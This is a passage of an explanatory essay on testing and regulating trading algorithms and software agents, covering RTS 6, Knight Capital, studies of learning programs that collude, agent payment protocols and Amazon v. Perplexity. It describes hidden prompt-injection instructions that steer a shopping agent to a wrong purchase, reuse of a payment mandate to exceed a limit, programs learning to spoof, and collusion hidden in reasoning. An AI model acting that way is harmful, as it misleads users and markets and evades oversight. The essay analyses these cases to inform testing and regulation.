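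Other conventions depend on how the program behaves. A *market maker* is a firm that commits to continuously quoting prices at which it will buy and sell, so that other traders can always find someone to deal with. *Spoofing* means placing deceptive orders. A trader with 100 shares to sell might bid for 10,000, wait for others to take this as a sign of demand and raise their own bids, sell to them, and then cancel the original bid. American derivatives law bans spoofing and defines it by the trader's intent to cancel the order before it executes.

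### What a firm must show before its algorithm trades

Neither the European Union nor the United States has anything like type approval for trading algorithms. The firm tests its own algorithm, and the authorities supervise the firm. The main European requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must have a clear method for developing and testing it, and a designated person must authorise the release. The method must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading.

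RTS 6 also requires *conformance testing*, which the European Commission says is meant to verify that the firm's systems communicate properly with the venue's and process market data correctly. The venue might check that an order arrives with the right fields and that the firm's software registers a partial sale. A program that bid for 10,000 shares and always cancelled could still pass if each message was correct, just as the delivery truck could pass an equivalent test if its indicators worked.

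A test of conduct has to examine which orders the program sends. Replaying recorded prices is an easy way to do this, but the recorded traders can't react to the program's orders, so a replay would not show whether those orders mislead anyone. Testing for that requires a simulated market with traders who respond.

Both regimes also require limits that apply however the program behaves. RTS 6 requires firms to check each order's price, value and volume before sending it, and to have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at every venue. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, explained that this doesn't have to be a single button. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already happened, so the function is only useful if someone uses it quickly.

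The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their controls must block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

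### Quotes at one cent

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about 20 minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the official investigation traced the fall to a trader selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on a share index. The trader used an algorithm that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

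At 9% of volume, selling 75,000 contracts requires total trading of about 833,000 contracts, or 42,000 a minute for 20 minutes. The 9% limit is less cautious than it sounds because volume is a poor measure of demand. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, each pass adds to the volume, so the algorithm sells faster even though no new buyer has arrived.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But for some shares nearly all the bids vanished. If the top three bids disappear from the invented order book above, the one-cent bid moves to the front and a market order to sell will sell at one cent, even though the exchange has ranked the bids correctly. Schapiro (2010), the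 SEC's chairman, told the Senate that one share that had opened above $40 traded at a penny.

Such bids were *stub quotes*, which market makers entered to meet their quoting duty when they did not want to trade. Some offered to sell at $100,000 a share. The SEC (2010) found that stub quotes accounted for a significant proportion of the day's trades at extreme prices, which were later cancelled.

The market makers had followed their rule, which required them to quote a price but did not say how close it had to be to the market price. This gap mattered less when people handled the orders, because a broker who saw a one-cent bid for a $40 share would probably have stopped to ask why. The automated orders had no such check. The fault arguably lay with the sellers, who could have prevented one-cent sales by setting a minimum price, but changing the quoting duty protects every seller, including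 those who don't know they need a minimum.

From 6 December 2010, market makers had to quote within 8% of the best price in the national market for most large companies' shares. If the best price for such a share was $40, a new bid could be no lower than $36.80. The band widened to 20% near the start and end of the day, and it was 30% for shares outside a trial of trading pauses. Prices could move a further 1.5 percentage points before the market maker had to replace a quote.

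The band moves with the market, so it would not stop a slide by itself. If someone sells to the market maker at $36.80 and that becomes the market price, the next bid can be 8% lower, and after ten such steps the bid could be about $17.40. The trial of trading pauses dealt with this by pausing trading in any share that moved more than 10% in five minutes, a limit this slide would pass at the second step.

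### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) attributes the loss to Knight's software, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.

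In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. When flagged orders reached that server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders because it no longer had the counter that would have stopped it. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

The exchanges accepted Knight's orders, so a conformance test that morning would probably have found nothing wrong with the messages. The SEC found, however, that Knight had violated Rule 15c3-5, so the case does not show that a firm can lose this much while complying with all the rules. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at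 an even pace, they grew by nearly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the software in about a second.

Knight's staff also made the problem worse. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm had no procedure for shutting down a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. An examiner could ask a firm to rehearse a shutdown and time it, since having a kill function does not ensure that anyone would use it quickly.

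Many of the orders were also short sales (sales of shares that Knight did not own) that Knight had wrongly labelled as ordinary sales. The SEC found that Knight broke its rules "willfully", although nobody had meant to send the orders. Under American securities law, people act willfully if they know what they are doing, even if they do not know they are breaking a rule.

### Rules that depend on intent

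The SEC could act against Knight because Rule 15c3-5 requires a firm's controls to be reasonably designed. The American ban on spoofing, however, applies only if the trader intended to spoof. When the trader is a person, or a program that follows a person's instructions, investigators can look for evidence of intent in emails and code.

A program that learns by trial and error may leave no such evidence. Suppose a firm rewards a program only for profit, and the program learns to place large bids that raise the price before it sells, then cancel them afterwards. Nobody at the firm told it to deceive other traders, and it may have no internal model of their beliefs. The people who bought at the inflated price still lose as much as they would to a human spoofer.

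Cancellations alone prove little, because honest market makers cancel constantly as prices move. To find out what triggers them, an examiner could run the same simulated market twice from the same starting point and let the program's small sale go through in only one run. If the large bids disappear only when the sale succeeds, the program probably placed them to help the sale. An honest market maker that has just sold shares usually has more reason to buy, so it would tend to keep or raise its bids.

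This would replace a judgement about intent with a measurement, much as the drone standards did for "well clear". Someone would have to set the threshold, and a firm could train its program to stay just under it. European law already relies less on intent. Its definition of market manipulation covers orders, including those from algorithms, that are likely to give false or misleading signals, and does not require proof that anyone meant to mislead.

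### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law has a similar difficulty because it relies on finding communication or an agreement between rivals. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs could achieve the results of a cartel without either.

In the model, a few traders know what an asset is worth, and their orders push its price towards that value. A simplified version shows why they would like to collude. Suppose two traders know that the asset is worth 1 more than its usual price, and each unit they order raises the price by 1. A trader who orders *x* while the other orders *y* earns *x*(1 − *x* − *y*). If each trader does the best it can given the other's order, both order 1/3, but their combined profit is highest if both order 1/4.

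| | Other trader orders 1/4 | Other trader orders 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You order 1/4** | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.104, 0.139 |
| **You order 1/3** | 0.139, 0.104 | 0.111, 0.111 |

When both hold back, each earns 12.5% more than when they compete, but either one gains by ordering more. A human cartel would need a way to stop its members from doing that.

Dou and colleagues replaced the traders with two programs that use *Q-learning*. Each program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each order size in each situation. It usually picks the size with the highest estimate, sometimes picks one at random, and updates the estimate based on the result. The programs received the asset's current value and its previous value and price, and could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row.

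When other people's random trading had little effect on prices and many investors traded without regard to news about the asset, the programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. The researchers then forced one program to order too much for a single period. In the next period, both programs traded aggressively and lost money, which punished the overtrading.

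When random trading was heavy, profits were also well above the competitive level, but the other program didn't react to the forced order. The high profits came from an error in learning that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose large orders earn 10 on average and small ones earn 9. If bad luck lowers the program's estimate for large orders to 7, the program stops placing them and never corrects the estimate. If good luck raises it to 13, the program keeps placing them and the estimate falls back towards 10. Only errors that discourage large orders persist, so both programs end up trading cautiously.

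Both kinds of behaviour made prices less informative and the market less liquid, but they need different remedies. Limiting a program's memory might prevent punishment, but the researchers warn that it could make the learning error worse.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers say there was none. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", particularly when all that happened was a shared mistake. The objection matters less to the investors on the other side of the trades, who lose money whether or not there was an agreement.

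There are better reasons to doubt that the result applies to real markets, and Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. Profits moved closer to the competitive level when more programs took part. In an earlier version, they noted that all the programs used the same algorithm and settings, which made collusion easier but was not essential to it. The programs also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to learn. At one trade a second, 20 million periods would take about 230 days of continuous trading in a market whose basic conditions never changed. Firms can train their programs faster in simulators, but in the real market those programs will face rivals they have never traded against.

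### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used paired runs to study language models and Q-learning programs. They copied a running market, forced one trader to deviate in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. They count high profits as collusion only if the rival responds in a way that makes deviating unprofitable.

Their results show why profits and order sizes are not enough. A common index scores trading as 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the level of a cartel. For two traders who always order *b* times the asset's value, measured from its average, the index is

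4 × (1 − 1.41*b*/*s*),

where *s* is the amount of random trading relative to how much the asset's value varies. If *b* is 1, the index is about −1.7 when *s* is 1 and about 1.2 when *s* is 2. The same program would therefore look fiercely competitive in one market and like a member of a cartel in another, although it ignores its rival in both.

Tran and Yu found that Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model trained by trading against copies of itself, could settle on ordering exactly the value stated in its prompt. When *s* was 2, it earned as much as a cartel would. But when the researchers forced the model to trade more, its rival did not respond, and the model traded the same way with no rival present. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, traded at almost exactly the competitive level without special training.

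In a separate price-setting game, only one of nine untrained models punished a rival for cutting its price, and most of those that wrote about price wars never started one. What trained models learned depended on their training partners. Copies of Qwen3-0.6B trained against a rival that matched every price cut kept their prices high but never punished a rival. Copies trained against a rival that cheated learned to match its cuts. When paired with their own kind, both could earn the same cartel profits, but only the copies trained against a cheater could punish a price cut, and they did so reliably in only four of nine training runs. A firm should therefore tell an examiner what its program trained against, and the examiner should test the program with unfamiliar rivals as well as with copies of itself.

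*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports that reasoning models tend to collude regardless of the firm's prompt, and that their written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal it. It proposes requiring such models to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions in real markets. If neither the prompt nor the reasoning shows what a model will do, there is little basis for finding intent, so testing behaviour seems right. But Tran and Yu's results suggest that a test based only on prices and profits would sometimes fail a program with a harmless habit. The tests should therefore include forced deviations. They could also vary whether the programs can communicate and whether someone in authority is pressing them for results, as *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) did with simulated sellers.

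### Where regulators and central banks stand

Regulators have approved learning systems in live markets without requiring tests of this kind. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, and they consider collusion between such programs to be largely outside current law. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use AI and similar technology, but withdrew them in June 2025.

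Central banks have mostly issued warnings. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, and that they could facilitate collusion without their managers intending or knowing it. A firm that deploys a learning program must still follow rules on testing, limits and shutdown that regulators wrote for more predictable software.

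Trading venues already run test systems to check firms' messages, and could begin to check the conduct of firms' programs by adding simulated traders to those systems. A venue could make one simulated trader depart from a convention the others follow, or let a small sale succeed in only one of two runs, and record how a firm's program responds. These tests couldn't reproduce every rival the program will meet.

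## Software agents and protocols modelled on human dealings

Software agents are programs, now mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision, such as shopping, booking travel or hiring other agents. Trading programs meet on an exchange, whose computer enforces some of the conventions, but these agents usually have no such venue. Engineers have written *agent protocols* so that agents from different companies can deal with each other. These are technical standards for how agents identify themselves, exchange messages, use services and pay. Many are modelled on forms that people developed for dealing with strangers, such as calls for bids, letters of authority and receipts.

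### Bids and introductions

In 1980 Reid Smith described the Contract Net protocol, in which programs divide work much as a builder hires subcontractors. A program with a task announces it, other programs bid, and the first program awards the contract to the best bidder, which later reports the result.

Smith designed the protocol for programs that cooperate. Suppose a depot announces a delivery, and two driverless trucks bid arrival times of 20 and 30 minutes. If one company owns both trucks, it has no reason to submit a false bid. If rival companies own them and the depot pays per delivery, either company could win the job by bidding 10 minutes and then arriving late, and all its truck's messages would still conform to the protocol. A human contractor who did this would risk a damaged reputation or a lawsuit, but the protocol includes neither penalty.

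Two protocols now in wide use start with introductions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data such as a calendar or a database. Under its 2025 specifications, the two sides first exchange the protocol version and features they support, and the agent can then request a list of tools and use one. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an *agent card* with its name, skills and address, and other agents can then send it tasks and follow their progress.

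Anyone can issue an agent card, just as anyone can print a business card. A digital signature can prove who issued the card, but not that the agent does the listed tasks well. Similarly, the MCP specification calls for users to consent before an agent uses a tool, but states that the protocol itself can't enforce this.

### A purchase under signed mandates

A software agent making a payment must do more than identify itself, because card systems assume that a person pressed "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, now hosts work on the specification. Rival protocols include one from OpenAI and Stripe that gives the shop a payment token limited to one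 merchant and one amount.

AP2 is built on *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers whom it may pay and how much. An *open* mandate only sets limits, while a *closed* mandate authorises one particular purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition gold trainers that cost $199. If the user won't be present for the purchase, it goes like this:

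1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One names the shoe, a quantity of one and a single shop. The other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
2. The user approves the mandates, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen that runs on ordinary code and not a language model. This produces the signature on them.
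3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it, which commits the shop to the price and terms.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its own key. They contain a *hash* of the signed cart, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the cart.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the user's digital wallet, which checks them and releases a payment token.
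6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks them and requests payment.

Several parties have to agree before the money moves:

| Who checks | What they check |
| --- | --- |
| Wallet | The signatures are valid, the shop is the permitted one, and $199 is within the $200 limit |
| Shop | The cart is the one it signed, and the shoe, quantity and shop match the user's limits |
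| Shop's payment processor | The token is for this cart |
| User's bank | Whether to approve the payment, as with any card purchase |

The shop must run its AP2 checks in ordinary code, even if it uses a language model to talk to the agent. The process can be quick. In the sample, the agent's last signature comes 19 seconds after the user's mandates.

Afterwards the shop signs a receipt for the checkout, and the payment processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt contains a hash of the corresponding mandate, so someone settling a dispute can confirm that all the documents concern the same cart. Here they would show that the user authorised up to $200 for this shoe, that the agent bought it for $199 and that the shop accepted the order. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how to decide a dispute. Even with a complete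 record, the outcome of a dispute may therefore depend on the card network's rules.

### The wrong shoes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy marathon shoes for no more than $200. The agent drafts a mandate that lists two acceptable products, a running shoe at $180 and a similar-looking fashion trainer at $199. The user glances at the list and approves it. The agent then reads a product page with hidden instructions for shopping agents to choose the trainer, and buys the trainer.

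Every check in the table passes. The trainer is on the list, the price is under the limit and the signatures are valid.

The mandate doesn't record that the shoes were for running. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, and it treats their conversation as private. The evidence in a dispute would therefore be a list that the agent wrote and the user signed, which might make it harder for the user to complain. Adding a line to the mandate, such as "for running a marathon", would at least record what the shoes were for.

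AP2's designers don't claim to prevent this kind of mistake. They assume that nobody can reliably stop *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads). They treat every agent as a potential attacker and try to limit the damage. This seems adequate for shoes. The user can lose at most $200, and the cart in AP2's sample comes with 30-day returns, an old retail convention that would probably fix the problem.

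It is less adequate for AP2's other example, buying two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The protocol has standard limits for items, shops, amounts and dates, but none for "close". The agent could list acceptable seats, but it would then be interpreting "close" itself, much as the maker of a driverless truck chooses what counts as a sufficient distance. The user also may not be able to return the tickets.

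An agent may also be able to exceed the spending limit by reusing a mandate. AP2 forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for several purchases at once, and it lets the wallet and the payment companies reject duplicates but doesn't require them to. If none of them did, an agent that ignored the ban could buy five pairs of the gold trainers for $995 under a $200 mandate. A wallet can prevent this by treating a single-purchase mandate as spent once it has released a token.

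### Robots.txt and voluntary compliance

A shop can refuse an agent that has no valid mandate, but other online conventions have no such check. The best known of these is *robots.txt*, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should not fetch. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. The standard states that the file does not control access, so a crawler (a program that collects web pages) can ignore it.

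Search engines had a reason to comply with robots.txt, because they needed websites' goodwill and websites wanted the visitors they sent. A crawler that gathers text for an AI system may send few visitors back, so both sides have less to gain from cooperating. For such crawlers, robots.txt has become more like a rule against deceptive trading, which traders can gain by breaking, than a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

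TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 3.3% of their requests in the last quarter of 2024 and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and the increase doesn't prove that crawlers became less compliant. If a crawler never reads the file and fetches pages at random, its violation rate will rise from 3% to 13% when websites increase the share of pages they bar it from from 3% to 13%, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

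A better test is to change the file and watch what crawlers do. Kim and colleagues at Duke University did this in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). They found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare set up new websites that barred all crawlers, then asked Perplexity, an AI search company, about them. The answers included details from the sites, and Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was using disguised crawlers. Perplexity disputed this.

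Robots.txt identifies crawlers by the names they report, so even a website that wants to forcibly block a crawler needs it to report its real name or must identify it another way.

### Whether a shopping agent must identify itself

Perplexity and Amazon have been in court over a similar issue since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Browsers send websites a *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. In his opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith treats this decision as central to the dispute, because such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

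An introduction normally helps both parties, but here it would have helped only Amazon. If a shop is likely to turn an agent away, the agent has a good reason to present itself as an ordinary browser.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Neither comparison fits well. Safari doesn't navigate a shop by itself, and a delivery app uses its own account with the restaurant, not the customer's. The Assistant is more like a friend who logs in to someone's account and places an order for them. Shops have never had a settled convention about whether that friend must say so,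 which leaves the courts or the companies to decide.

Amazon argued that Perplexity's Assistant posed security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery method for Amazon's customers. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

The case has gone back and forth:

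| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Amazon sues under federal and Californian computer-crime laws |
| 9 March 2026 | A district court bars Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems; the appeals court then suspends the order |
| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancels the order |
| August 2026 | Amazon asks the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider |
| 10 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit leaves its ruling in place |
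| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint that relies on contract law |

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports the request to the full court, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports the outcome.

The August ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The browser on the user's machine requested the pages, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions. The judges therefore found that it was probably the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary users.

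Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that Amazon can't use computer-crime laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine. But the ruling is narrower, because the judges limited it to the evidence before them and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that counts as access.

They did not decide whether a shopping agent must identify itself, and they left Amazon free to set rules in its terms of service. Amazon has since used those terms against Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which it began blocking on 20 September. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Relying on the terms is awkward for Amazon because the people who agreed to them are its customers, whom it probably does not want to sue.

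AP2 would not resolve the dispute either. A signed mandate proves that the user gave permission, but Amazon's complaint is that the shop did not. AP2 leaves other protocols to determine which agents a shop will deal with. Visa, for example, has published one in which agents sign their requests so that shops can recognise them. Shops could encourage agents to use such a protocol by offering benefits such as a faster checkout. If shops use it mainly to block agents, the agents' makers will probably avoid it.

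### Tests of messages and tests of conduct

The MCP and A2A projects publish conformance tests, which mostly check that a program sends and answers messages in the required form. Such tests would not detect that an agent had bought the wrong shoes, but they are useful because small ambiguities can stop a payment. For example, AP2's payment mandates give amounts in cents, so $199 is written as 19900, but its sample budget, apparently meant to be $1,000, is written as 1000.00. A checker that compared the two numbers directly would reject a $199 purchase, while one that converted them first would accept it. A shared test case would establish which result is correct.

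In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the resulting guidelines as voluntary and does not mention certification, but it includes plans for security evaluations that consumers could use to compare agents. These evaluations could test conduct, such as whether an agent follows hidden instructions, but they would cover only part of whether it does what the user asked.

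Private certification has gone a little further. In 2025 a company launched AIUC-1, a standard linked to insurance for AI agents. It includes tests of how an agent behaves under attack.

A fuller test of a shopping agent would give it tasks with known right answers, put hidden instructions on some of the pages, and count the wrong purchases that its mandates allowed. By the 3/*n* rule that applies to clean driving records, 300 such tasks without a mistake would put the error rate below about 1%. The tasks would have to resemble users' real requests, including vague ones.

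### Conventions that language models form themselves

Testing one agent at a time can miss habits that develop only when agents deal with each other. Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this with a *naming game*. They put language models into groups and repeatedly paired them at random. Both models in a pair chose a name from the same list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they did not. Each model had access only to its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a shared name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference for them.

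This is close to Lewis's account of a convention, since any name would have worked as well if everyone had used it. But no person chose the outcome, and an examiner could not have predicted it by testing a single model.

The researchers then added models that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. The number required depended on the model and on which name was already established. The share required also varies among human groups. Ashery and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which about 25% of a group was enough, and real-world estimates ranging from 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership to 0.3% for some changes in language and social behaviour.

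A simple invented model shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose every ordinary agent copies whichever of two practices most of its last three partners used. If a share *p* of all agents use the new practice, the chance that at least two of the three did is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Suppose a committed 10% of agents always use the new practice. At first, only 2.8% of the others copy them. This slightly raises the share of agents using the practice, so a few more follow, but the process stops when that share reaches about 17%. If the committed share is 12%, the process continues until everyone has switched. The threshold is one ninth, or about 11%. If agents remember five partners instead of three, the threshold rises to about 16.5%.

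A software update could push a population overnight past the threshold at which a committed minority can change a convention. If one company supplies 30% of the shopping agents in a market, and an update gives them all the same fixed habit, those agents become a committed minority even if nobody intended it. People rarely change their habits all at once unless a government plans it, as Sweden's did when the country switched to driving on the right in 1967.

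The naming-game experiment is weak evidence about real commerce. The names meant nothing, whereas a shopping agent has instructions from its user and has to deal with shops, banks and the law. An agent that strongly prefers one practice may also resist a minority that would have changed its choice in the game.

But the result weakens one argument for relying on human conventions. Where people keep right, a driverless car should too, because most other drivers are people. In a market where most buyers and sellers are agents, the best choice depends on what the other agents do. A human convention, such as not placing orders one intends to cancel, could then disappear even if every agent followed it when its maker tested it.

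Makers can protect some conventions by enforcing them in code, as when a wallet blocks payments above the user's limit. For the others, a marketplace's operator could simulate its own mix of agents, add some that always follow a different convention, and increase their share until the rest switch to it. This would show the operator roughly how much deviation to tolerate before intervening, although it would have to repeat the simulation whenever a large supplier updated its agents.
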